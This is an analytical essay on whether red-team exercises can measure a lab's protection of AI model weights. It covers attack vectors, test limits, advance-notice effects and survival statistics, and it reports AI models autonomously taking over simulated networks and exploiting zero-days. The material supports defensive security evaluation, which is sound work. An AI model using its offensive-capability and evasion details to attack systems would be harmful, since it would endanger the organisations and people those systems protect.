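| Compromising credentials (4) | All, including phishing and password guessing (4) | – | – |
| Undermining access control (4) | Flaws in its code (1) | Weak encryption or authentication (1) | Deliberate backdoors, and secret keys held by others (2) |
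| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Misconfigurations, spare copies, weaker ways to log in (3) | – | – |
| AI-specific (5) | Flaws in machine-learning software, and prompts that make a model run code (2) | Reconstructing or imitating the model from its answers (2) | A sabotaged machine-learning supply chain (1) |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | – | Isolated networks, signals leaking from equipment, wiretaps (3) | – |
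| Physical access (7) | – | Entry, planted devices, devices kept elsewhere, tampering with hardware (5) | Armed break-in, military takeover (2) |
| Supply chain (3) | – | – | All, unless the supplier agrees to a test (3) |
| Human intelligence (5) | – | Fake job applicants, and access approved for outsiders (2) | Bribery, extortion, pressure on the whole organization (3) |
| Total (38) | 12 | 14 | 12 |

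An exercise like Merrow's can therefore try about 12 of the 38 vectors. Those 12 may cover more or less than a third of the risk, because vectors differ greatly in how often attackers use them and how well they work. Phishing alone probably accounts for more thefts than several of the rarer vectors together.

How much the gaps matter depends on the attacker. RAND judged eight of the vectors likely to be infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Omitting those eight does little harm in a test that imitates criminals, but a test meant to support a claim of SL4 or SL5 could then miss the methods that distinguish OC4 and OC5 attackers from weaker ones.

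Zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about, are a good example. RAND reports market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single one. A well-funded red team might use one or two. RAND argues that defending against an attacker with 50 is a different problem, because such an attacker can also break the monitoring software and the second line of defence. A test can imitate part of such an attack by giving the team control of one protective layer after another and checking whether the remaining layers hold, but it can't establish how many zero-days a government has.

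For some attack vectors, a dedicated test works better than a general exercise. One expert told RAND that many secret government networks run automatic checks for unintended contact with the internet, and that such contact happened about 300 times a year. A four-week exercise might easily miss a connection that lasts an hour. Specialists can also try to reconstruct a model from its answers, without attacking the network. That would be worth doing, since expert opinions RAND gathered on the difficulty of this ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

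Expert judgement, the obvious substitute where nobody can run a test, is weakest on much the same attacks that tests leave out. RAND's experts largely agreed about how feasible the ordinary digital attacks were, but gave widely varying answers on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual access to networks, four categories that an ordinary remote exercise may not test at all. RAND's feasibility scores don't fill the gap for Merrow either, because they are ratings from 1 to 5 rather than probabilities, and mostly assume a target with only the basic protections of SL1.

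More permissive rules could let testers try some of the attack vectors that are now excluded. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. These exercises would include state techniques that commercial testers cannot replicate. Nevo's list does not include bribes or threats, so evidence about those would still have to come from elsewhere, for example from showing that no employee, however willing, can copy the weights alone.

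## How does a red team differ from a real attacker?

Even if Merrow lifted every restriction in its rules of engagement, its red team would still differ from a real attacker. It would attack on dates agreed with the client and stop after four weeks, and its members would not risk prison. Most of the differences make a real attacker more likely to succeed, but a few make the red team more likely to succeed.

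### Money, patience and fear of being caught

States have the largest resource advantage over red teams. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, counted about 61,000 military and civilian staff in the Pentagon's cyberspace organizations, plus more than 9,500 contractors. Many of them defend or run networks rather than attack them, but even 1% of the staff would be about 600 people, far more than a company could hire for a red-team exercise. States can also buy zero-days. At the top price RAND reported, $2.5 million, a single zero-day would cost at least three times as much as one of the Pentagon's own assessments.

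A state can also save a zero-day for its most important target. Red teams have less reason to hold anything back, and their clients expect to learn how they got in. DOT&E requires its assessment teams to disclose fully how they found and exploited each weakness.

A patient attacker can wait until the target is vulnerable. Suppose that five times a year, Merrow takes a week to repair a newly announced flaw that would let an attacker in. A four-week test on dates fixed in advance has about a 40% chance of overlapping with at least one of those weeks, while an attacker who can wait a year has all five to try. DOT&E estimated in FY2019 that attackers could turn most new flaws into working attacks within 30 days, and thought that defenders probably couldn't repair all of them in time.

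Real attackers also choose their targets. A criminal who will take any victim's money can move on to an easier one, so good protection may reduce the number of campaigns as well as p. This helps Merrow less against an attacker who specifically wants its weights. That attacker can use illegal routes that red teams must avoid, and can return with a new method a few months after failing.

Fear of being caught can make a real attacker weaker than a red team. A red team that gets caught only loses an exercise, but a criminal may go to prison, and a spy agency may lose tools that took years to build, because defenders elsewhere can start looking for them. Attackers with that much to lose may give up where a red team with a deadline would take the risk. The theft of model weights is a partial exception, since a thief who has already copied the file may not mind if the lab notices afterwards.

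### Replaying known methods

Adversary emulation makes a red team's test more like a real attack. Testers collect published accounts of one group's past attacks and repeat the steps against the client. Many use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' tactics and techniques. The client then knows which attacker the result refers to, and a later team can repeat the test.

The main weakness of this approach is that it replays methods somebody has already seen and published. The catalogue omits methods nobody has noticed, which are probably the hardest to detect. Once a method is public, defenders can prepare for it and attackers can drop it.

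Suppose a group uses published methods in 60% of its campaigns, with a 10% chance of success, and new methods in the other 40%, with a 70% chance. Its overall p is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 34%, but a red team that emulated only the published methods would estimate p at 10%. If the organization then improves its defences until the published methods work only 2% of the time, the measured p falls from 10% to 2%, while the true p falls only from 34% to 29%.

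Testers with access to secret intelligence can do somewhat better, but even the Pentagon's teams face this limit. DOT&E wrote in FY2023 that its teams couldn't fully imitate advanced adversaries because intelligence about them was so highly classified. It was also supporting work on a tool that changes the signatures of red-team software so that virus scanners don't recognize it. If a scanner stops a test because it recognizes the testers' software, that is poor evidence that it would stop a criminal using different software.

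Known methods are still worth testing because many of them still work. According to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for FY2018, unsophisticated attacks too often put military missions at risk. A successful emulation reveals a real problem, but if the defence holds, a real attacker might still succeed with a method the emulation left out.

### Comparing tests with real incidents

Red teams that aren't copying a particular group may choose methods that real attackers seldom use. In July 2026, Expel compared the two using incidents its analysts had detected for customers. On endpoints (computers such as laptops and servers), red teams tried to steal passwords more often than real attackers did, by 17 percentage points, and tried to evade defences less often, by 13 points. Only real attackers set up ways to keep their access, and only they copied data out, which is the step a lab most needs to test.

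In cloud infrastructure the gaps were only about five points, although moving from one system to another appeared exclusively in red-team incidents.

Expel is a vendor, and it recommends its own threat report as a guide to realistic testing. Its comparison gives percentages but not the number of incidents behind them. Cloud infrastructure accounted for 2.5% of all incidents, and red teams accounted for 32.2% of those. If Expel had handled 10,000 incidents, about 80 of the cloud incidents would have come from red teams and 170 from other sources. For a tactic that appears in 15% of incidents, chance alone could then produce a gap of about nine points between the two groups, so a five-point gap would mean little. The endpoint gaps are larger but also hard to judge without the counts.

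The data also exclude every attacker that Expel's analysts missed. If the analysts quickly shut out real intruders but let red teams continue, red teams would appear to move around more than criminals.

DOT&E's evidence suggests that red teams and real attackers are more alike. It found that red teams in exercises from FY2014 to FY2017 preferred stolen passwords and other credentials to software flaws, and it notes that credential theft is also among the most common steps in real breaches. DOT&E's and Expel's findings may be compatible. Expel suspects that criminals get passwords through phishing before they reach the victim's computer, whereas red teams often extract them from the computer once they have access to it.

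### The Pentagon's red teams and state attackers

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has repeatedly found that the department's red teams lag behind the states they are supposed to imitate. In FY2018 it reported this gap and warned that unrealistic tests could give commanders "a false sense of confidence". The teams lacked the time and money to develop new tools, and the best of them had more work than they could handle.

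A year later DOT&E described the gap as "widening". Most teams operated at or below the level of a moderate threat, and none could routinely operate like an advanced state. DOT&E listed eight red teams certified by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, but could no longer use several of them effectively because their skills had declined so far. It also monitored more than 60 tests of new military equipment in FY2019, and most used attackers much more limited than an advanced adversary.

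In FY2022 DOT&E attributed the gap between red teams and real attackers to too little time on the network, limited tools, deficient techniques, unrealistic rules of engagement, and no start-to-finish campaign planning. A bigger budget would help with the tools but wouldn't change the rules of engagement. In FY2023 DOT&E expected that replacing the experts who had left would take many years. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reported that the testers still lacked the tools and expertise to deal with threats such as AI and cyberattacks. In *Test and Evaluation Resources* for FY2025, DOT&E asks for fully staffed red teams and more expertise in cloud systems, radio links and AI.

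DOT&E has an interest in stressing shortages, since these reports are partly requests for money. But it also admits that its own tests are too easy, and it reported better defences in several of the same years.

DOT&E has reduced one part of the gap, the difference in time, by running operations that last much longer than the usual one or two weeks. By FY2019 these operations had uncovered critical weaknesses that nobody had detected before. The extra time probably helped, though a fresh team might have found some of them in two weeks.

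The operations have since become more ambitious. In FY2023 they supported seven commands, and in that year's six-month operation the teams used intelligence about real attackers to pick specific targets. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists six campaigns and describes teams using their access to commands in one part of the world to attack targets in another. These changes don't give a team a stock of zero-days or replace the experts it has lost, and DOT&E expected the longer operations to close only the part of the gap that comes from lack of time.

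### Which results carry over to a stronger attacker

RAND's grades of attacker build on one another, so an OC4 attacker can do anything that an OC3 attacker can. If it is also willing to, its chance of success must be at least as high:

p(OC2) ≤ p(OC3) ≤ p(OC4)

A lower limit on p for one grade therefore also applies to every stronger grade, and an upper limit also applies to every weaker grade. The table shows the 95% limits from tests by an OC3 team.

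| Result of the tests | p for OC2 | p for OC3 | p for OC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeded in one campaign out of one | No lower limit | At least 5% | At least 5% |
| The defence held in 59 campaigns out of 59 | At most 5% | At most 5% | No upper limit |

Even after 59 campaigns in which the defence held, a state with a zero-day in Merrow's storage software might succeed every time. A single success by the OC3 team, on the other hand, reveals a route that a state could use too. The limit of 5% makes this evidence look weaker than it is, because a state would usually be better at finding that route and would have others to try. (Once Merrow closes the route, the success becomes weaker evidence about both attackers.)

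If a lab's defence holds against criminals, its board might still worry slightly less about states, because a lab that stops criminals is probably better run than average. Suppose half of all labs are strong and half are weak. Criminals succeed in 10% of campaigns against strong labs and 60% against weak ones, while states succeed in 80% against strong labs and 95% against weak ones. Before any test, a state has an 88% chance of succeeding against a lab chosen at random. That chance falls only to 85% if the lab stops one criminal campaign, and rises to 93% if it doesn't.

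Red teams had failed against at least two headquarters, and DOT&E reported for FY2022 that network defences had improved against low- and mid-level threats. But it said it had limited data on whether missions could continue under attack by an advanced adversary.

The ordering doesn't hold if the weaker team had something the stronger attacker lacks. A red team that starts with an employee's login may succeed where a state working from outside would not. A spy agency may also refuse to use a noisy method that worked for the testers. AI and human attackers don't fit on a single scale either. On the university network, each got into a machine that the other missed.

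### How results age

Attackers keep improving after a test ends, so p can rise even if the defence stays the same. For example, on 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, as the think tank CSIS describes in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the change by testing models on the same simulated company network, which takes 32 steps to take over and which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* compares Mythos with six other models that had the same computing budget. Mythos took over the whole network in three of its ten runs, while the other six models never did in a combined 40 runs. If every run had had the same chance of success, there would have been only a 0.6%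 chance that all three successes were Mythos's.

At first Mythos could not complete another simulated network, which included industrial control systems. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected organizations completed it in three of ten attempts. Neither network had active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The results therefore show that p had risen against weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether Mythos would get into a well-defended one.

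Epoch AI, a research group, also combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them measuring how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It was less clear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic was by then offering up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so some of the increase may have come from searching harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos found only one minor flaw.

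An attacker who relies on a new flaw has to find it and then exploit it. If each campaign has a 50% chance of finding one and a 20% chance of then exploiting it, p is 10%. If better AI raises the chance of exploiting it to 60%, p rises to 30%, even though the attacker is no better at finding flaws. An attacker can skip the search if the flaw has already been announced, so the weeks Merrow takes to install a patch become more dangerous.

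Defenders can use the same models. Epoch AI reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks said it completed a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. But this lowers p only for organizations that fix the flaws the tests find, and attackers will soon catch up. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, discusses a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. In Uren's reading, the agencies believe it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking AI out of malicious hands.

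An attacker's grade can therefore stay the same while its abilities change. A criminal group in 2027 may have tools that only states had in 2025, so an upper limit from an old OC3 test may not apply to it. Human skill still matters, as Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) argues, so groups may gain very different amounts from the same model.

AI's cyber capabilities are improving so quickly that long gaps between tests are hard to defend. In November 2025 AISI estimated that these capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. European banks may go three years between tests, during which AI's capabilities would double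 four or five times at the slower rate and seven or eight times at the faster one. The first test's result would then be a poor guide to attackers three years later, although p need not double each time capabilities do.

### What a dated result should state

A reader who sees a test result a year later needs to know what the attackers had at the time. Besides the outcome, a useful record would state:

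- the dates of the campaign and of the last major change to the systems
- the strongest AI models available to the public, and the models the team actually used
- the team's computing budget, its tools for directing the models, and whether the models' safeguards restricted it
- the number of zero-days the team had, and the date of the newest published flaws and methods it tried
- the strongest grade of attacker that the team could credibly imitate

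Merrow might record that in the four weeks to 29 March 2026, the defence held against one team that imitated an OC3 group and had public AI models, $5,000 of computing and no zero-days. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview nine days later. The record would still be accurate, but the board would know not to apply it to attackers with newer models.

Merrow could keep an isolated copy of the tested systems, with a decoy in place of the weights, and run each major new model against it. If a new model extracts a decoy that older models could not reach, p has risen for that kind of attack and the old result no longer holds. If the new model also fails, the result remains useful for similar automated attacks. The copy has no employees to deceive and no defenders on duty, so Merrow would still need people to test how employees and defenders would respond. A fixed expiry date for the result would be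 simpler, but it would be a guess about how fast attackers will improve.

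## What happens when defenders know a test is coming?

Expecting an attack changes how people respond to it, but not how a server does. If Merrow's defenders know that a red team will attack in March, they may investigate alerts that month that they would ignore in April.

Defenders who know a test is coming can change its result in three ways. First, they can be more alert, though only for about as long as the test lasts. Second, managers can temporarily add staff or switch off risky services before the test begins. Third, defenders can adapt to the testers' habits. This adaptation lasts longer, but real attackers may not share those habits. All three lower the red team's success rate but may do little to lower a real attacker's. The best-documented cases involve armed guards and airport screeners rather than computer networks.

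### Guards who had seen the attacks

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee makes parts for US nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003, its guards faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two of them, but they won all four. The site's manager became suspicious and started an inquiry. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirms that two of the guards who took part had watched the computer simulations of all four attacks the day before.

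Both guards denied that this had influenced what they did. But when the inspectors watched the simulations, they found that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. They concluded that nobody should rely on the result.

Live tests at Y-12 cost $50,000 to $85,000 each, so the site simulated most attacks and used live tests to check some of the simulations. Two guards had seen the scenarios beforehand, so the site could not tell whether the defenders won all four tests because the simulations were too pessimistic or because the guards knew what was coming.

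The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar behaviour going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, replaced less prepared guards with better ones, and kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby. Some guards had reportedly smeared mud or Vaseline on the sensors that register simulated gunshots. The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to support them, and two employees whom witnesses named denied leaking test information. The evidence for the June 2003 leak is much stronger than the evidence for a pattern lasting two decades.

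The company that supplied the guards had also helped plan the tests, and the inspectors recommended that the department reconsider this arrangement. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes another leak at Y-12, during an inspection that followed a real break-in in July 2012. This time guards obtained the questions for a written test. According to AP's *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the inspector general thought other sites might have had similar undiscovered leaks.

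### Extra guards at nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tested power plants with mock armed attacks, called force-on-force exercises, since 1991. In the first decade it gave plants up to 12 months' notice. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) examined all 80 reports from that period and found that plants had prepared for at least 45 of the tests by adding guards, barriers or defensive positions, or by giving guards extra training.

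| Defences during the test | Tests | Attackers won at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| As in the plant's security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |

The gap is 32 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 53 points. The plants chose whether to reinforce, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement. It would overstate that effect if well-run plants were more likely to reinforce, and understate it if plants that knew they were weak were more likely to.

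The table may also put some plants in the wrong row. An NRC official told GAO that in 52 of the first 55 tests, plants had used an average of 80% more guards than their plans required, although the reports mentioned extra guards in only 11 cases. If the official was right, at least seven of the 35 supposedly normal tests also had extra guards.

A plant could send the additional guards home after the test, because they weren't in its security plan and the NRC could enforce only what was in the plan. The test therefore measured a defence that might have existed for only a few days. In November 2000 the NRC stopped letting plants add guards, barriers or defensive positions for a test, but it completed only eight more tests before suspending the programme after the attacks of September 2001.

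When the NRC restarted the exercises, it shortened the notice to between 8 and 12 weeks. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* found that guards could still pick up useful clues. In the three inspections GAO watched, the NRC used the same schedule of day and night attacks, and the attackers usually struck soon after the agreed period began. At one plant, an employee's gestures during a safety tour may have revealed that evening's targets. At another, guards could see the attackers getting into position.

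Plants now also receive the attackers' approved plan before the exercise, according to a 2026 NRC staff paper. They need it to write instructions for the controllers, who act as referees, and they can object to parts they consider unrealistic. The plant has to keep the people who have seen the plan apart from the guards. The NRC judged the defence effective in 30 of the 33 exercises it conducted in 2025. Because plants get notice of these exercises, the figure can't show how often the defence would have been effective without notice.

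In April 2026 the NRC approved a plan to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028. Plants will then lead the exercises and the NRC will observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said this would turn the programme into a "dog-and-pony show" (Bangor Daily News, 2026). The NRC will still review and approve the scenarios, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026).

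Requiring approval of the attack plan can stop a plant from choosing an easy attack, but the guards may still hear about the plan before the test. That risk depends largely on whether the people who write the plan work separately from the guards, an arrangement the inspectors at Y-12 had wanted the Energy Department to consider.

### Covert tests at airports

In 2015 undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got banned items past airport screeners in 67 out of 70 attempts, or about 96%. ABC News obtained the figure from officials the department had briefed, and CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015) reports that government officials then confirmed it. In one attempt, a tester set off a metal detector, but the pat-down that followed missed a fake bomb taped to the tester's back.

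These tests were covert, so the figure is some evidence of how screeners perform under ordinary working conditions. It doesn't measure the effect of advance notice, because there is no matching figure for screeners who knew testers were coming.

Airport screeners sometimes knew a covert test was coming. AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing* (2007) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that screeners in San Francisco and in Jackson, Mississippi, were warned of covert tests in 2003 and 2004. In April 2006, an official at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, sent an email with the subject "Notice of Possible Security Test". It went to more than 650 employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Airport tests reveal major security flaws*.

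Kip Hawley, who then headed the TSA, denied that the email was a tip-off and said the agency had worried that terrorists might be posing as transportation officials, according to AviationPros' *TSA*. The Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General (2009) concluded that TSA officials had compromised its covert testing methods and made no effort to report it. The motive matters for discipline, but it doesn't change the effect on the test results, because a screener who read the email would have been looking out for testers either way.

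### When preparation is real improvement

Preparing for a test can also make an organization safer. The US Energy Department gives its nuclear sites up to a year's notice and lets them upgrade their security beforehand. GAO explains that a site must write any upgrade into its permanent security plan, and that inspectors return to check that the upgrade is still in place. The upgrades therefore last beyond the test, and the result reflects the security the site will have afterwards. The department also told GAO that yearly exercises encourage sites to maintain their security.

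Without such a rule, the benefit can be very small. Suppose Merrow's defenders detect 90% of intrusions during four announced test weeks and 40% during the other 48 weeks. The tests would show a 90% detection rate, but an attacker who picks a week at random would face an average rate of 44%, because (4 × 0.9 + 48 × 0.4)/52 ≈ 0.44.

Defenders' adaptation to their testers is harder to judge, because the organization keeps what it has learned. The lessons the SILENTSHIELD agency had learned from its internal red teams barely helped it in CISA's no-notice test, but they would have helped against any attacker who worked like those teams.

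Evaluations of security products have the same problem. MITRE, which publishes the ATT&CK catalogue, evaluates products by imitating known groups of attackers. In several rounds it told vendors beforehand which group it would imitate. Critics object that vendors can tune a product to that group's published methods and then advertise an excellent score. The tuning may well help customers whom that group attacks, but the score probably overstates how well the product would detect other attackers. A second evaluation using an undisclosed group would measure that better.

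Suppose Merrow's defenders circulate a list of planned responses before each exercise and then report more of the red team's activity. This would be a real improvement if the list covered intrusions in general and they kept using it between exercises. If the list mostly described the red team's usual tools, or if the defenders forgot it within a month, Merrow would only have become better at exercises.

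### Why organizations give notice

A surprise mock attack on a nuclear plant's armed guards could get somebody killed. NRC's *Force-on-Force Security Inspections* gives safety and logistics as reasons for advance notice. The plant needs two sets of guards during the exercise, one to take part and the other to protect the plant from real attackers.

Computer defenders can mistake a test for a real attack. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) warns that they might shut down critical servers, report the incident to the bank's supervisor or go to the police. It may be worse if defenders who expect a red team in March notice a real intruder that month and assume that it is the red team.

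Secrecy also takes up the time of the people who manage it. The ECB estimates the weekly hours that the leader of the control team (the trusted agents) will spend in each phase, which add up to about 410 to 950 hours over the whole process. Announced tests need management too, but without secrecy the leader could ask the defenders what they have seen.

### How European banks keep a test secret

European regulators accept these drawbacks because an alert defender would distort the result. DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, requires some firms to undergo tests modelled on TIBER-EU. In its technical standards for these tests, the European Commission reasons that security staff who knew about a test would probably be "more observant and alert than during normal working conditions".

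A test begins when the authority notifies the firm. The firm appoints a leader for the control team, which should be as small as possible, and gives the test a code name. Only the control team, the firm's top management, the testers, the authority and the company that researches likely attackers may know about it. The ECB says the authority may withhold the certificate showing that the test took place if the firm improperly tells its defenders about it.

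The control team has to follow what the defenders are doing without revealing the test. The ECB wants the control team to let the defenders respond as they would to a real attack, and to step in only if the response would harm the business or involve outsiders. If someone detects the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret, and the authority checks the proposal. The control team tells the defenders about the test only after the active attack phase ends. The defenders and testers then go through the attack again together within ten weeks.

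The 12-week minimum for the active phase probably makes leaks less harmful, because few defenders could stay fully alert for that long. However, as a last resort, the firm can continue a test by having the testers and defenders work together, and the European Commission counts that time towards the minimum. The result's value as evidence therefore depends partly on when the defenders found out.

These precautions do more to prevent extra alertness among defenders than to prevent temporary hardening of the bank's systems. Top management has to approve the scope of the test, and the ECB's timetable allows about 24 weeks for preparation and another four to six for research on attackers. The control team usually includes a senior executive, who can be the firm's head of information security. An executive with half a year's warning could bring forward repairs without telling the defenders why.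 This is good for the bank if the repairs last, but the test then measures the bank's security after the repairs rather than at the time the authority notified it.

### Measuring the effect of notice

An organization can find out how much notice matters by deciding at random when to give it. Merrow could schedule 20 one-day attacks of similar difficulty over a year, pick ten at random, and warn the defenders on duty on the mornings of those ten. If Merrow chose which attacks to announce, it might tend to pick the riskiest ones, and a comparison of detection rates would mix the effect of notice with the effect of risk. The person who decides whether the defenders detected an attack shouldn't know whether they had a warning.

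Suppose defenders detect 9 of 10 announced attacks and 4 of 10 unannounced ones. The best estimate is that advance notice raises the detection rate by 50 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 75 points.

The lottery can also be used to check whether the gap is just luck. If notice made no difference, the defenders would have detected the same 13 attacks whichever ten days Merrow had announced. Only 2.9% of the possible draws would put nine or more of those 13 attacks on announced days. Counting equally large gaps in the opposite direction doubles this to 5.7%. Merrow would have fairly good evidence that notice helps its defenders, but only a vague idea of how much. If the true detection rates were 90% with notice and 40% without, measuring the gap to within 15 percentage points would take about 56 announced attacks and 56 unannounced ones.

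Real attackers don't announce themselves, so the board should mainly use the result from the unannounced days. Four detections in ten attacks give a 95% interval of 12% to 74% for the detection rate. Even this rough figure can change the estimate of p considerably. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time if the defenders detect it and 80% of the time if they don't.

- With notice, p is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 17%.
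- Without notice, p is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 52%.

The experiment may change how the defenders behave. If they know that Merrow is running unannounced attacks, they may be more alert every day, which would make the measured effect of notice too small. Or they may relax whenever they haven't had a warning, which would make it too large. Spreading the attacks over a year reduces the first problem, and never telling the defenders about some attacks reduces the second. Merrow should also give warning of an attack on a few days when none takes place, because defenders who treat everything as an attack would have a perfect detection rate, and only their false alarms would reveal the problem.

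Defenders warned on the morning of an attack have little time for upgrades, so this experiment mostly measures alertness. Merrow would need other comparisons to measure the other two effects.

| Effect | One group of attacks | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Extra alertness | Defenders get a warning that morning | Nobody gets a warning |
| Temporary hardening | Managers get a month's notice, defenders get none | Nobody gets a warning |
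| Adaptation to the test | Unannounced, with methods the testers have used before | Unannounced, with unfamiliar methods |

To measure hardening, Merrow would have to draw lots for whole months rather than days, because an upgrade made for one attack would still be in place the next day. It could then repeat the attacks a few months later to see which upgrades had lasted. To measure adaptation, it would need familiar and unfamiliar methods that are equally hard to detect, which it could check by trying both on an organization that has never faced its testers.

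## Can time and effort measure protection better than success or failure?

If Merrow's red team copies out the decoy, the board should also ask how long it took. Suppose a team needs an average of two weeks to reach its objective at a weakly protected organization and four weeks at a strongly protected one, and its chance of success doesn't change from week to week. In a 12-week test, the team succeeds against 99.8% of the weakly protected organizations and 95% of the strongly protected ones, so a success raises the odds that an organization is weakly protected by only 5%. But a success on the second day nearly doubles those odds, and one at ten weeks cuts them to about a sixth.

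Testers can grade a campaign in at least five ways.

| Outcome | What the testers record |
|---|---|
| Time to objective | Calendar time from the start until the attack succeeds |
| Effort | Team-weeks of work, so two teams working for three weeks count as six |
| Stage reached | The furthest point, such as entry, an administrator's account, the storage servers or the copied file |
| Time to detection | Time from entry until the defenders recognize an intrusion |
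| Cost | Wages, tools, computing and anything the team buys |

Elapsed time and effort can differ a lot. A team that waits three weeks for an employee to open an email may do only a day of work in that time. Iannacone and Bridges propose a single score in dollars, which adds the cost of the defenders' labour and equipment to the damage an attack does. They concede that accurate inputs are hard to find. For stolen model weights, any estimate of the damage would be little more than a guess.

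### Campaigns that stop too soon

Many campaigns end before the attack succeeds. These are censored observations, which give only a minimum for the time a success would have taken. Suppose three teams attack Merrow. One copies out the decoy after 5 weeks, another does so after 12, and the third stops at 20 weeks without it. The average is 8.5 weeks if the third team is left out, and 12.3 weeks if its 20 weeks are counted as a success. Both averages are too low, because the third team would have needed more than 20 weeks.

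Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They draw a survival curve, which for red teams would show the chance that the defence is still holding after each length of time. The curve starts at 100%, and each success lowers its current value by the share of running campaigns that succeeded. One of three campaigns succeeds in week 5, so the curve falls by a third, to 67%. One of the remaining two succeeds in week 12, so it falls by half, to 33%, and stays there until the data end in week 20. If a fourth team had stopped in week 8 without succeeding, it would count among the campaigns running in week 5 but not in week 12, and the curve would fall to 75% and then to 37.5%.

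Estimating the chance of success beyond week 20 requires an assumption about the rate. The simplest is that the rate is constant, in which case the best estimate is the number of successes divided by all the time spent, including the third team's:

2/(5 + 12 + 20) = 2/37 = 0.054 per team-week

If the rate r is constant, the chance of success within t weeks is 1 − e^(−rt), which is 75% for 26 weeks. Leaving out the third team would have wrongly raised it to 95%. The 75% estimate is still very uncertain because it is based on two successes. The 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.007 to 0.2 per week, so the chance of success within 26 weeks could be from 16% to 99%.

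The calculation also assumes that a team's closeness to success did not affect when its campaign ended. If Merrow's trusted agents halt a team because it is about to break into a live server, the team was probably close to succeeding. Treating that campaign like one that ended on schedule would make Merrow look safer than it is.

### Forty quiet weeks and a patient attacker

Suppose instead that red teams spend 40 team-weeks on Merrow and never get the decoy. The 95% upper limit on their success rate r is then 0.075 per week, found by solving e^(−40r) = 0.05. This is the rule of three (3/40), with team-weeks in place of campaigns.

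An attacker who spends 200 team-weeks, or about a year's work for four teams, could still have a chance of success as high as 1 − 0.05⁵, or 99.99997%, so the test rules out almost nothing for that attacker. To lower that limit to 10%, Merrow would need about 5,700 quiet team-weeks, which is more than a century of work for one team.

These figures treat all team-weeks as interchangeable. Suppose one way into Merrow takes a team ten weeks to prepare. One team with 40 weeks could finish preparing, but ten separate teams with four weeks each could not, though both total 40 team-weeks. A constant rate can't represent this difference, so it matters how closely real attacks follow one.

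### Where the constant rate came from

Engineers describe a machine's reliability as the chance that it runs for a stated time without failing. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed measuring security in a similar way. They replaced time with effort, because a system that nobody attacks could go for ever without a breach. Their security function is

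R(e) = P(E > e)

where E is the effort that the next breach requires. Effort includes money, skill and preparation as well as hours. A bribe, for example, takes hardly any time, but a bigger one is more likely to work.

Littlewood and colleagues gave reasons why the rate of success might rise or fall as effort grows. Attackers probably try their best ideas first, which would lower the rate, but they also learn, which would raise it. Someone trying 1,000 possible passwords without repeats has a 0.1% chance of success on the first guess and a 100% chance on the last, if all the others have failed. The two tendencies might roughly cancel out and leave a constant rate. Some systems might also resist any amount of effort, so that the survival curve levels off above zero. Littlewood and colleagues left these questions to experiments with "tame" attackers.

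Some of the same researchers then ran a small trial, described in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993). They let 13 computer engineering students attack a network of 22 workstations at a Swedish university, where the students had ordinary accounts. Over seven weeks the students sent in 37 reports of attacks and 25 of breaches, almost half of them in the first few days. Nine students tried to gain full control of a workstation by restarting it in a special mode. All nine succeeded, and seven went on to control the central server.

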